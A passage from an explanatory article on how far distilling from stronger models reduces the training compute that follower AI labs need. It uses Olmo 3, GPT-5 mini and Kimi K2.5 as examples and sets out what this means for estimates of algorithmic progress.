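Across a broader range of tasks, the savings from distillation look smaller. The fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions they were distilled from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

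Ho concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Closed developers could also prevent distillation by restricting access to their best models.

Even a modest saving from distillation can greatly change the rate of algorithmic progress that a comparison implies. If distillation from a stronger model cut Kimi K2.5's compute to a third, Moonshot would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP without it. If o3 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed would then have fallen 2.9× a year rather than 12×. The 12× rate would still be right for catch-up, but 2.9× would be a better guide to progress at the frontier.
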